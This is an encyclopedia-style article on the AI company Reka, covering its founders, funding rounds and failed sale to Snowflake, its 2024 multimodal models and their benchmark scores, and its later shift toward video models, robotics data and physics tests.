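# Reka AI: the company, its multimodal models and its safety policy

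## Reka's founders, funding and failed sale

Reka AI, or Reka, is a private Californian company that trains its own AI models and sells businesses access to them. Researchers from DeepMind, Google Brain and Meta founded it in 2022. It specialises in multimodal models, which take in more than one kind of data, such as text, images, video and audio. Reka is small for a company that builds such models, with about 50 employees in the summer of 2025, when investors valued it at over $1 billion. Reka called itself a laboratory "building foundational intelligence for the physical world" when it announced a merger with the video-generation company Moonvalley in June 2026.

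A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers quote how many there are as a rough measure of size. Reka Flash, the company's mid-sized model, has 21 billion (21B). Models read and write in tokens, each of which may be a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Training a model from scratch means starting from random parameter values, which is more expensive than adapting a model that another developer has already trained. Reka said that it trained its first product, an assistant, from scratch. ETCentric's *Yasa-1* (2023) described the assistant when it was previewed. A developer releases open weights when it publishes a model's trained parameters for others to download and run.

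### The founders

Dani Yogatama, Cyprien de Masson d'Autume and Qi Liu founded Reka. Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, wrote in *Custom AI models for the enterprise* (2023) that the firm had worked with the three for several months before they started the company.

Yogatama, the chief executive, is from Indonesia. He finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 and was a researcher at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, from 2016 to 2022, according to SXSW London's speaker biography, *Dani Yogatama*. He also worked at the Chinese company Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley and on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI startup Reka emerges from stealth with $58 million*. De Masson d'Autume was a research engineer at DeepMind during the same years and worked on Gopher,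 a large language model, and AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. Liu spent time at DeepMind, Facebook AI Research and Microsoft Research before and during his doctorate at Oxford. His own page describes him as an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong and co-founder of Reka.

Toews lists Yi Tay and Mikel Artetxe among the people Reka recruited in its first year, but later accounts call them co-founders. Tay came from Google Brain (a Google research group that has since merged with DeepMind) and Artetxe from Meta. Tay had worked on PaLM 2, Google's main language model of 2023, and became Reka's chief scientist.

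De Masson d'Autume is Reka's chief technology officer. The Decoder described him that way when the company launched publicly in 2023, and labindex's *Reka*, a directory entry from after July 2025, still lists him in that role.

Reka's *Who We Are* describes the company as "remote-first", with people in California, Seattle, London, Zurich, Hong Kong and Singapore.

### The first money, 2022 and 2023

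Radical Ventures led Reka's seed (early-stage) funding round in 2022 and took a seat on the board. Toews did not say how large the round was.

Reka raised a larger round, of $50 million, in June 2023. Hu (2023), in *AI model startup Reka raises $50 million led by DST Global Partners*, reported for Reuters that the investors included DST Global Partners (the financier Yuri Milner's firm) and Snowflake (which stores and analyses data for businesses). One unnamed source told Hu that the deal valued Reka at about $300 million. PitchBook, a database of private investments, has the same figure. Reka had no revenue at the time. Yogatama said Reka would spend the money on computing power from Nvidia, the chipmaker, and on a business team.

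Other outlets gave the sum as $58 million. ETCentric's *Reka AI Raises $58 Million to Customize LLMs for Enterprise* treated all of it as a single Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first large round, and listed Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, among the investors. Toews, whose firm invested in both rounds, put the Series A at $50 million. The larger figure probably includes the seed round, which would then have been about $8 million. The Decoder's account fits this, since it named DST Global Partners and Radical as joint leaders of the $58 million, and DST led the Series A while Radical led the seed round.

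In 2023, investors were backing Reka's plan to sell small models. Reka had a method of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model keeps part of the large one's ability and costs much less to run. Reka would train one large multimodal model, distil a small one from it for each customer, and let the customer own the small model and run it on its own machines. Snowflake liked the idea because its clients worry about where their data goes. Christian Kleinerman, a Snowflake senior vice-president, told Reuters that clients could run such models inside Snowflake with a guarantee of privacy.

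### The Snowflake talks

Snowflake had a competitive reason to want more than a shareholding in Reka. In the same week as Reka's 2023 announcement, Snowflake's rival Databricks bought MosaicML, a start-up with its own language models and training software, for $1.3 billion. Databricks then used the purchase to launch a training toolkit and help build a new language model. Snowflake released its own language model, Arctic, in April 2024. Reka had just released Core, its largest model, which it presented as a competitor to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

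On 16 May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Snowflake was in talks to buy Reka for more than $1 billion. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake in talks to acquire AI model developer Reka AI* (2024) pointed out that this was over three times Reka's valuation in June 2023, and that the company probably had few sales. At that price, a buyer would have been paying mainly for the team and what it might build next.

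The talks were over within the week. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Talks to Acquire Reka AI Said to Fizzle With No Deal* (2024) reported this on the evening of 21 May, American time, again citing unnamed people. Neither company commented, according to Bloomberg. The two reports came five days apart, but the negotiations may have lasted much longer, because they were already under way when the first report appeared.

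Yogatama explained the failed sale more than a year later, when he announced a new investment. He told Bloomberg that the deal fell through after "both companies decided it made sense to move independently", a remark that OODA Loop's *Snowflake, Nvidia Back New Unicorn Reka AI in $110 Million Deal* repeated. He said that he was still working with Snowflake. He did not say which company lost interest first or whether price was a factor.

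### Yi Tay's return to Google

Tay left in late 2024, about half a year after the talks ended. In *Returning to Google DeepMind*, published on his website, he says he left mainly because he still thought of himself as a scientist and wanted to go back to research, though he had learned a great deal about running a business. He does not mention Snowflake.

In the post, Tay describes how hard the job had been on him. He learned that his wife was expecting their first child just as he left Google for the start-up. Over the next year and a half, his physical and mental health suffered and he put on 15 kilograms. He also had to cope with unreliable chips and computing suppliers, which had not been his problem at Google. A Google recruiter stayed in contact for over a year, and Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, had dinner with him in Singapore and reminded him that Google was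 great. Tay went back to Google as a senior staff research scientist under Quoc Le, his former manager.

The departing chief scientist was proud of what he left behind. Reka's Core model had briefly placed the company among the top five organisations on a public leaderboard, and he wrote that a technical team of fewer than 15 people had built the model. Yogatama put the whole company at about 20 employees in mid-2024. Losing a chief scientist is serious for a company that small, even if he left on good terms.

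In *2025 introspections*, Tay (2025) writes that he has since co-led the training of the Gemini model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and begun building a Google DeepMind team in Singapore.

### The 2025 round, and how much Reka has raised

In July 2025 Reka announced a $110 million investment from backers including Nvidia and Snowflake. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake, Nvidia Back New Unicorn Reka AI in $110 Million Deal* (2025) put the company's valuation at over $1 billion, more than triple its 2023 valuation. Its staff had grown from 20 to 50 in a year. Alfianto's *Bukan Sekadar Pengguna AI, Founder Asal Indonesia Bangun Teknologi yang Dilirik Global* (2026) still called Reka a unicorn (a private company worth at least $1 billion) in October 2026, when Yogatama joined Endeavor, a network for entrepreneurs.

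Reka's total funding is less certain. Tay wrote in his farewell post that the company had raised over $100 million "in batches", and elsewhere on his site he puts the amount raised during his time there at $120 million. Publicly announced funding came to only $58 million by the time he left. If the $120 million figure is right, Reka raised about $62 million between the summer of 2023 and late 2024 without announcing it at the time.

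The published figures do not settle whether the $110 million announced in July 2025 included that money. In its press release, Reka (2025) described "new funding" from "new and existing investors" but gave no breakdown. SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI startup Reka AI raises $110M at $1B valuation* (2025) called it fresh. If all of it was fresh, Reka had raised about $230 million by then. But start-ups sometimes collect a round in instalments and announce the sum at the end, which would be consistent with Tay's word "batches". In that case the total was about $168 million, and only $48 million of the $110 million arrived after Tay left. Labindex also gives $168 million, but this is not independent support, because adding the two announced figures produces the same number. The word "new" in the press release is weak evidence for the higher total.

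Either total is far smaller than the funding available to a leading laboratory. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it was raising $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. On these figures, that round alone is more than 170 times the most Reka could have raised in its first three years.

Two of the backers that kept Reka independent, Nvidia and Snowflake, also do business with it. Nvidia makes the chips on which Reka had planned to spend its first large round. Snowflake is a customer, and its vice-president of AI engineering, Vivek Raghunathan, told Bloomberg that Reka would supply it with models and other services. Nothing suggests that either backer controls Reka, but their investment is weaker evidence of its prospects than the same sum from a purely financial investor would be, because each may have had commercial reasons for wanting the company to carry on.

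### Independence by choice or by default

The Snowflake talks came during a run of deals in which large technology companies hired AI start-ups' leaders and staff without buying the companies. Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, announced $1.3 billion of funding in the same month of 2023 that Reka announced its $50 million. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and paid for a licence to its models. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and several other employees of Adept, which was building software agents and had raised $350 million in a single round in 2023. That deal also included a licence. Google then paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of his team at Character.ai, a chatbot company, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

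All three had far more money or a far higher price than Reka, and none kept its founding team. H Company, a Paris start-up with four DeepMind alumni among its five founders, also lost founders despite raising $220 million in its seed round in 2024. Three left within three months, citing "operational differences", according to Sifted's *H Company CEO Charles Kantor replaced by former Palantir exec* (2025). Kantor, the chief executive, followed a year later. Reka's record looks steady by comparison. It lost its chief scientist but kept its chief executive, and then more than doubled its staff.

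Yogatama says Reka chose to stay independent, and Snowflake's later investment supports his account. Snowflake had looked at the company closely enough to discuss buying it for $1 billion, and a year later it invested more money, which it is unlikely to have done if the talks had revealed a serious problem. Raghunathan called Reka "one of the rare independents" and said it had proved it could compete, though he was speaking for a shareholder.

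The first evidence for a failed sale is the talks themselves, since managers set on independence do not usually let a negotiation at a stated price get as far as the newspapers. Tay's departure also fits. The Information described a new pattern in late 2024, in which founders left for bigger rivals after their companies had explored a sale without signing one, and illustrated the article with a photograph of the Reka team. This can be worse for the owners than what happened at Character.ai, where Google paid for Shazeer. Tay describes an ordinary return to his old employer and mentions no payment to Reka. However, the reasons he gives, the research and his health, are enough to explain the move without any disappointment over Snowflake, so his departure is only modest evidence about the sale.

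Reka's valuation in July 2025 was about the same as the one under discussion in May 2024, after fourteen months in which the company had grown from 20 people to 50. If Reka turned down a firm offer of over $1 billion to hold out for a higher price, it had not got one by then.

On balance, "failed sale" is the better description of what happened in May 2024. The owners were willing to discuss selling, and no sale followed. The only named source for the claim that the decision was mutual is the chief executive, who made it a year later while announcing good news. Staying independent after that was more of a choice, since Reka raised money and hired when it could have looked for another buyer. It could do so only because investors, including the former would-be buyer, were willing to fund it.

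## Core, Flash and Edge: the models of 2024

Reka released three multimodal models in the first four months of 2024. Edge, with 7 billion parameters, and Flash, with 21 billion, came out in February. (Reka gave the name Edge to a different model in 2026.) Core, the largest, followed on 15 April with improved versions of the other two. Reka did not disclose Core's size. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the technical report released with Core, describes how the company built all three.

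### Data and design

Reka trained Edge on about 4.5 trillion tokens of text and Flash on about 5 trillion. It gave no figure for Core, which was still in training when the report came out, so all of Core's published scores are for an unfinished model.

About 25% of the data related to computer code, 30% to science and engineering, and 10% to mathematics. Roughly 25% came from web pages, and 15% was deliberately multilingual text. These shares add up to 105% because the categories overlap. A Japanese web page about programming, for example, could count as code, web and multilingual data. The multilingual part covered 32 languages, and Reka added the whole of Wikipedia in 110. The team adjusted the proportions by hand after a few small experiments. The team also used large collections of images, videos and documents but did not give their size.

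The models have two main parts, encoders and a decoder. The encoders turn an image, a video or a recording into lists of numbers that the language model can process in the same way as text. The decoder then writes the answer one token at a time, using the encoders' output and what it has already written. It produces only text, but that text can include a request to search the web or run a piece of code, and the results then go back to the model.

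Most chatbots have only a decoder for text. In a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Yi Tay declined to detail Reka's exact set-up but explained why someone might add an encoder. A decoder can use only earlier tokens, while an encoder processes the whole input at once, which lets engineers compress a long input there. An encoder-decoder model also takes about as much compute to run as a decoder-only model with half the parameters.

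The rest of the design was conventional. The team called it the "Noam" architecture, after Noam Shazeer of Character.ai, who had devised parts of it. It included rotary position embedding, a way of marking word order that can extend to texts longer than those used in training. The standard models read 8,000 tokens at a time, and Reka made versions of Flash and Core that read 128,000. In the team's tests, these versions could find a password hidden in texts of up to about 256,000 tokens.

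### Post-training

Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, had two stages. Reka first trained each model on prompts paired with good answers, some from public collections and some its own. Then it used reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this Reka used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each adjustment small so that training stays stable.

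Another Reka model scored the answers. This is much cheaper than paying people to read every answer, but a scoring model from the same family may miss the mistakes that the model being scored tends to make. Reka ran a couple of rounds of this process. It also hired outside companies to collect data from human annotators, who used Reka's own software.

### Training on rented chips

Reka rented its chips from several suppliers. At its peak it had about 2,500 Nvidia H100s and 2,500 A100s, an older and slower Nvidia chip. More than 90% of its computing power arrived only in mid-December 2023. Tay told Latent Space that for a long time before that, the company had only 500 A100s while it waited for H100s that were repeatedly delayed. Flash and Edge each needed only several hundred H100s for several weeks, while Core needed thousands of chips for several months.

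The chips often failed. A cluster consists of nodes, which are servers with several chips each. Training spreads one calculation over all of them, so one bad node stops the whole job. Ormazabal and colleagues published failure rates for four suppliers, whom they did not name. At the supplier with 2,000 chips, Reka had more than 20 node failures a week in the early phase and 3 a week once the cluster stabilized. Another supplier's cluster of only 100 chips began with more than 30 a week, while a third supplier's 300 chips had about one node failure every five weeks from the start. The team found that new clusters failed less often if earlier customers had already used them for large training jobs.

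Tay, then still chief scientist, called renting chips a "hardware lottery" in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup*, because customers could not tell in advance what kind of cluster they would get. Some clusters failed every few hours, and some had storage so slow that saving a copy of the model timed out. Suppliers delivered months late, and some accidentally deleted Reka's saved copies. At Google, Tay had once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and it never failed. He thought the same job on rented chips would have failed within days.

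Reka bore most of the cost. Tay explained on the podcast that if one broken machine stops a 500-machine job for four hours, the supplier thinks the refund should cover only that machine, while the customer thinks it should cover all 500. Someone also had to restart the job, sometimes in the middle of the night, and the pre-training team had at most five people. The team built its own monitoring tools and installed its own file system.

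The shortage of chips also changed how the team made decisions. A large laboratory normally tests a design on small models, keeps what works, and repeats the process at several larger sizes. Reka could run only a few small trials, so it changed many things at once and relied on instinct. Tay called these "Yolo" runs (from "you only live once") and credited their success to the team's earlier experience of training such models. Tay is a founder explaining his own success, but the dates support his claim that Reka ran few trials. Flash came out about two months after most of the chips arrived, which left little time for a long series of experiments.

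### Benchmark scores

Reka described Core as "on par with or better than leading models" in its press release, *Announcing the Latest Addition to Our Leading Multimodal Models* (2024), but wrote in the technical report that Core "approaches" the best ones. The table gives the scores behind both descriptions, as percentages reported by Ormazabal and colleagues.

| Test | Core | Flash | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini Ultra |
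|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.2 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 92.2 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 76.8 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 74.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 50.2 | 35.7 |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | 56.3 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.2 | – | 77.8 |
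| Perception Test (questions about video) | 59.3 | 56.4 | – | – | 54.7 |

Core roughly matched GPT-4 on everything except MMLU, but this was "an older version" of GPT-4, according to a footnote in the report. The research group Epoch AI judges that the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most capable language model for about a year. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released shortly before Core, is a better measure of the frontier in April 2024. It beat Core on all five tests for which it has a score, with a 12-point lead on GPQA, the hardest of them.

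Core's best result was on video, where even Flash beat Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model. Few models were compared, though, because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's model accepted video.

Reka did not run the rival models on the main benchmarks but copied their scores from other publications. Most of GPT-4's scores came from Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3. Comparing copied scores is risky because developers pose the questions in different ways. *VHELM* (2024), a Stanford-led evaluation of models that read images, warns that small changes of procedure can alter results significantly. A gap of a point or less, such as Core's lead over GPT-4 on GSM8K, therefore does not show which model is better. Tay told Latent Space that nobody cares whether a model gets 91 or 92 on GSM8K, and that the usual tests had lost their value because their questions had leaked into training data.

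The smaller models did better for their size. Edge beat Mistral 7B, a popular open model, on all eight tests that Reka chose, and Google's Gemma 7B on seven. On MMLU, Flash scored 75.9 and Meta's Llama 2 scored 68.9, though Flash has less than a third as many parameters. Flash also beat Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters. Reka copied most of the rival scores here too, but differences in procedure can't easily explain several of the wider margins, such as Edge's 54.3 to Gemma's 32.3 on programming. These results mattered commercially because Reka planned to sell small models.

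Reka charged $10 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Core, which was not especially cheap. The Decoder (2024) listed GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newer model, at $10 and $30, and Claude 3 Opus at $15 and $75.

### Blind ratings

Reka also paid an outside company's raters to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. A rater saw a prompt and up to four answers from models picked at random. Reka used these ratings to compute Elo scores. As in chess, the gap between two scores predicts how often the higher-scoring side will win. On questions about images, GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures) scored 1201, Core 1130, Flash 1082 and Claude 3 Opus 1073.

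The higher-rated model's expected share of rater preferences is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the rating gap. GPT-4V led Core by 71 points, and 10^(−71/400) is about 0.66, so its expected share is 1/1.66, or about 60%. By the same formula, Core, with a 57-point lead over Opus, should be preferred about 58% of the time.

These percentages leave out every comparison in which the rater had only a slight preference or none. Reka used the same rule in a later test, where about 71% of the comparisons on ordinary prompts counted as ties. If ties were as common in April, the two models were close. GPT-4V would have clearly beaten Core on about 17 prompts in every 100 and clearly lost on about 12, and the raters would have had no clear favourite on the other 71.

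Core did worse on text alone. It scored 1091, against 1227 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1185 for Opus, so raters with a clear preference would choose GPT-4 Turbo over Core about 69% of the time. Core scored 29 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

The press release described the image test as the work of "an independent third party". The raters were independent, but Reka chose the prompts and the competing models. Over 43% of the prompts asked for a description of an image, which is not among the hardest tasks for such a model. The test included an earlier Gemini Pro, which scored 1011, but not Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Reka included that model in its benchmark table. Core's second place depended on this omission, as Reka's next test showed.

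### Vibe-Eval

A few weeks later Reka published *Vibe-Eval* (Padlewski, Bain and colleagues, 2024), its own test for models that answer questions about images. It has 269 prompts, each with a correct answer written by a person. Most of the prompts use photographs and screenshots that the staff took themselves, so that no model could have seen them in training. The staff wrote 169 ordinary prompts with no restriction on difficulty, and accepted the other 100, the hard set, only if Core got them wrong.

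Core was also the automatic marker. It read the question, the model's answer and the correct answer, and gave a mark from 1 to 5 without needing the image. One prompt shows a pair of scissors beside a tape measure and asks how long they are. They run from about 113 cm to about 130 cm on the tape, so they are 17 cm long. Core answered 20 cm and wrote that the measurement began at zero. It then gave its own answer 2 out of 5 for trying to use the tape. Padlewski and colleagues found that Core was generally a generous marker, especially on hard prompts, and that its marks did not separate strong models from weak ones very well.

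Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 60.4%, followed by GPT-4V with 57.9% and Core with 53.7%. Human raters, again from an outside company, put GPT-4V first with an Elo score of 1290 and Gemini 1.5 Pro second with 1254. Flash was third with 1133 and Core fifth with 1109.

The overall figure is unfair to Core because Reka built the hard set out of Core's failures. On the ordinary prompts, which avoid this problem, human raters put Core narrowly ahead of Flash and Opus, as in April, but the top two models were 109 and 188 points above it. Even the smaller gap is wider than April's 71 points. This time Reka used OpenAI's 9 April version, which may be newer than the one in the first test. Either way, Reka's own results are evidence that two models were clearly better than Core at its speciality.

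Reka's technical staff also graded the models' answers to the hard prompts. They graded strictly, and nearly all the models scored about equally badly. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V did clearly better.

The oddest finding was that on some prompts the large models failed while two of the smallest, Edge and an open model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded. In one example, someone sitting on a giant toy bear asks what colour their hat is. Both small models correctly answered blue, but Core and GPT-4V answered black. Padlewski and colleagues guessed that large models rely too much on knowledge from text and too little on the picture. They offered only a few examples, so the pattern is worth investigating but not established.

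Outside researchers made Vibe-Eval one of the 21 datasets in *VHELM* and used a different model to mark the answers. None of the 22 models they tested was Reka's, so the results gave no independent check on Core. *WildVision*, a study of 20,000 real conversations about images, provides a partial check on Flash. It found that GPT-4V was better than both Flash and Opus at simple visual recognition and reasoning, and Reka's own ratings had the three in the same order.

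### The public leaderboard

The best outside evidence on Core comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that the research group LMSYS opened in 2023. Visitors enter any prompt they like and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced this method, which also produces Elo scores. Reka controlled neither the prompts nor the choice of opposing models.

This is the leaderboard on which Tay recalled a top-five place for Reka. He also wrote that Core had entered it in May 2024 as the seventh-best model and had beaten the early versions of GPT-4. The Arena's ratings of 8 May bear him out. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model above Core's 1199, and no other company did. At least seven models had higher ratings, which would make Core eighth, but Claude 3 Sonnet was ahead by a single point, so seventh is fair if near-ties share a place. GPT-4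 had 1189 in its version of March 2023 and 1165 in that of June 2023. (The podcast's introduction promoted Core to the "fifth best model in the world", which confuses models with organisations.)

Core did better in the Arena than with Reka's own raters. It trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 53 points in the Arena, compared with 136 points behind the same version in Reka's text test. This may be partly because Reka entered a newer version of Core, dated 1 May. Reka's practice of ignoring slight preferences also tends to widen the gaps, and the Arena's prompts were often easy. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) used a language model to check over a million of them for seven signs of difficulty, and only about 20% had six or more. So many visitors typed only a greeting that thinning out the most common prompts removed 8.6% of the votes.

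Easy prompts hide differences between models. Li and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model not much bigger than Edge, did about as well as the March 2023 GPT-4 on English prompts in general but fell well behind it on hard ones. Core's 10-point lead over the same GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that it was the better model. The Arena also tested only text at the time. LMSYS (2024) added images in June, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both newer than Core, took the top two places.

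It is reasonable to say that Core "approaches" the leading models, a remarkable result for so small a team, but "on par with or better than" is justified only on video. Core had caught up with the GPT-4 of 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models by the time it appeared, and they kept improving them. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. Two days later it had an Arena rating of 1289 and Core had 1195, a gap at which voters should prefer GPT-4o about 63% of the time.

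## From chat models to robots and cameras, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 Reka published the weights of Reka Flash 3, its next important model after Core. Flash 3 is smaller than Core, with 21 billion parameters, the same number as the 2024 Flash, and it is built to write out its reasoning before it answers. Over the next nineteen months Reka moved away from chat. It built a small model for cameras and robots, paid people to film their housework, merged with a video-generation company and previewed Rho-1, a single model meant to understand video, generate it and control robots.

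### Flash 3 and the products built on it

Reka says it trained Flash 3 from scratch and then fine-tuned it on synthetic and public data. The last stage was reinforcement learning with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). In this method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score. The algorithm compares each score with the average score of the other answers, then makes answers that scored above that average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely.

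Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. PPO, the algorithm Reka used in 2024, normally needs an extra network to estimate the expected score. RLOO estimates it from the model's other attempts instead, which saves memory and computing power.

Some of the scores came from another model and some from fixed rules. Rules work well in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, and they avoid the blind spots of a scoring model. Reka said it had aimed to improve the model generally rather than specialize it in either subject.

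Reka called Flash 3 the best open model of its size and "competitive" with OpenAI's o1-mini. It also compared Flash 3 with QwQ-32B, a Chinese open model about 50% larger. QwQ did much better on the 2024 questions of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but the two were comparable on the 2025 questions. The newer questions are the better guide because they had less time to leak into training data, but there are only 30, so one extra correct answer adds more than three percentage points.

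Flash 3 has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, even commercially. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, lists it at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, roughly a hundredth of what Reka had charged for Core. The European Open Source AI Index's *Reka Flash* found that the finished weights of the updated Flash 3.1 were available, but not its training data, training code or base model (the version before post-training). Other developers can therefore run and adapt the model but can't reproduce it.

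At the end of March 2025, Reka (2025) presented tools that detect objects in live video, track them over long periods and search recordings. It suggested uses in manufacturing, agriculture and security, and said it had trained the underlying model on millions of hours of licensed video. In July, Reka (2025) released Flash 3.1, with improved programming skills. The model powers Reka Research, a product that searches the web and a customer's private documents to answer complex questions. The European index classes Flash 3.1 as a text model, so Reka seems to have kept for its own products the version that could process visual input.

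### A small model for cameras and robots

In March 2026 Reka (2026) released a new vision-language model called Edge, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Like the 2024 model of the same name, it has 7 billion parameters, but Reka designed the new one for "physical AI", the industry's term for models that perceive, predict and act in the physical world. The company wants to put it in robots, drones, cars, smart glasses and cameras, which often can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

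Edge has an encoder with 657 million parameters and a language model with 6.4 billion, which Reka trained from scratch. The encoder is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the image. It cuts a large image into tiles and turns each tile into 64 tokens. For a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, Edge needs about a third as many tokens as other models of its size.

Fewer tokens mean faster answers because every token must pass through all the layers of the language model. With a third of the tokens, most of the work of reading the image falls to about a third. The savings are greater in attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens and so falls to about a ninth. But the model still writes its answer one token at a time, so the total time falls by less than the work of reading the image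 does. Encoding an image in only 64 tokens also leaves less room for small print and other fine detail.

Reka's measurements fit this account. Edge processed 5.46 images per second, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B or Nvidia's Cosmos Reason2 8B. Reka also claims on its research page that average response times are 2.4 times faster, but does not name the model used for comparison. Reka ran all three models on its own cluster with the same software, which is a fair way to compare them. However, it sent 32 requests at a time, as a busy data centre might. A robot usually handles a few camera feeds on a much weaker chip, so Edge's advantage there could be larger or smaller.

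Storing each parameter in 4 bits helps Edge fit on small devices. Reka says this cuts the model's memory use from 13 GB to 5 GB and keeps over 98% of its performance. On two tests of video understanding, MLVU and MMVU, Reka reports scores of about 72 and 73, roughly double those of Cosmos Reason2 and close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger Google model.

Edge has a stricter licence than Flash 3. According to Reka's description of the model, only those with yearly revenue below $1 million can use it commercially for free. A car maker would have to negotiate terms, so the open weights also serve as a free trial for the customers Reka most wants.

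### Testing whether models understand physics

In April 2026 Reka published PhysicalRealismBench, which tests whether vision-language models can detect when a video breaks the laws of physics. This matters for robots because one that loses track of an object passing behind a box may act dangerously. Of the benchmark's 550 computer-generated videos, 500 formed 250 pairs, each showing the same scene once with a violation and once without. In the other 50, an object passed behind something and reappeared normally, to catch models that report violations where there are none.

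There were five kinds of violation: an object might move without a cause, vanish, pass through something solid, change shape, or hover or fall wrongly. For each video, the model had to answer yes or no to whether each kind occurred. The right answer was yes for only 250 of the 2,750 questions. A model that always answered no would be right 91% of the time, so plain accuracy is useless here.

Reka instead used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real violations that it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. If there were 250 real violations and a model raised 250 alarms, 100 of them correct, its precision, recall and F1 would all be 40%. The model that always output "no" would find no violations and score zero.

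Under the stricter main score, a correct alarm counted only if the model also named the right object and the frames in which the violation occurred. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 39.5%.

Reka later enlarged the test to 1,300 videos and added a sixth type of violation, objects that appear from nowhere. In Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench-U*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 60.1%, and the lowest score was 14%. The increase in the top score does not reliably measure progress, because the videos had changed and GPT-5.5 received the frames as separate images.

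Reka printed a random number on each of a video's 120 frames and asked models to read the numbers back. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 72% of them correctly and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus read none, but both read all of them when Reka sent the same frames as individual images. When the numbers ran in order, Gemini's score on the video rose to 100%, so it was probably inferring the numbers on frames it had not read. A model that skips frames will miss an object that jumps between two of them, even if it understands physics well.

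Models also did much better when Reka gave them each object's position as text. On videos of objects that move without a cause, this raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 141%. Reka concluded that the models have learned the physics but fail to extract the facts from the picture. This is plausible, although coordinates also make the task easier by removing the need to measure.

The matched pairs and exact labels make this a careful test, but Reka designed it and ran all the models itself. Reka says that children would easily solve such tasks but does not report testing any people. The videos are simple simulated scenes, which are good for finding out why a model fails but give little idea of how often it would fail in a real kitchen.

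### Ten thousand hours of housework

Reka also paid people to record real housework by wearing phones on their heads while they cleaned, cooked and put away groceries. A robot learning to fold laundry needs footage from the viewpoint of someone doing it, with the interruptions left in. Reka points out that people don't upload such videos because nobody would watch them. Its dataset, RekaDaily-10k, has 10,865 hours of raw footage. Reka also cut and captioned 10,200 hours, producing about 6.4 million clips that average under six seconds.

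Short clips can mislead without the context of the full recording. If someone loads a washing machine, leaves for twenty minutes and comes back, a frame from the middle shows only a person walking through a room. Reka says it designed its captioning process to use the whole session, and each clip includes a timeline of the activities in the full recording.

The dataset is free to download and use commercially, which makes privacy a serious concern for footage shot inside homes. Reka says the people filming consented and were told to record other adults only with their agreement. Software checks each clip for details such as a face in a mirror or a name on a prescription, and a person then decides whether to blur them or drop the clip. Reka admits the screening is imperfect and promises to remove any such details that others find.

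For training robots, the main gap is that the captions describe what a person did but not the exact movements. About 3,000 hours include motion-sensor data, but it comes from the phone on the wearer's head, not from the hands. Reka's other large dataset of 2026 contains 10,000 hours of the video game Counter-Strike 2 with the player's action recorded for every frame, but it doesn't show household tasks such as laundry.

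Reka also offers to film whatever other companies need for their own models. It says its collection network, Claru, has more than 100,000 paid contributors. Income from this work would not depend on Reka's models being the best, since Reka could sell data to its competitors.

### Moonvalley and video in real time

Reka announced on 11 June 2026 that it had joined forces with Moonvalley and gained another AI team. It said the aim was to advance "models and infrastructure for physical AI". Moonvalley specialised in generating video, which filled a gap because Reka's 2024 models could accept video as input but produce only text.

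Before Rho-1, Reka worked with Nvidia to speed up a 30-billion-parameter video generator, as Reka's *Real-Time Video Generation* describes. The generator uses diffusion, the standard method for making images and video. A diffusion model is trained on pictures with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's description.

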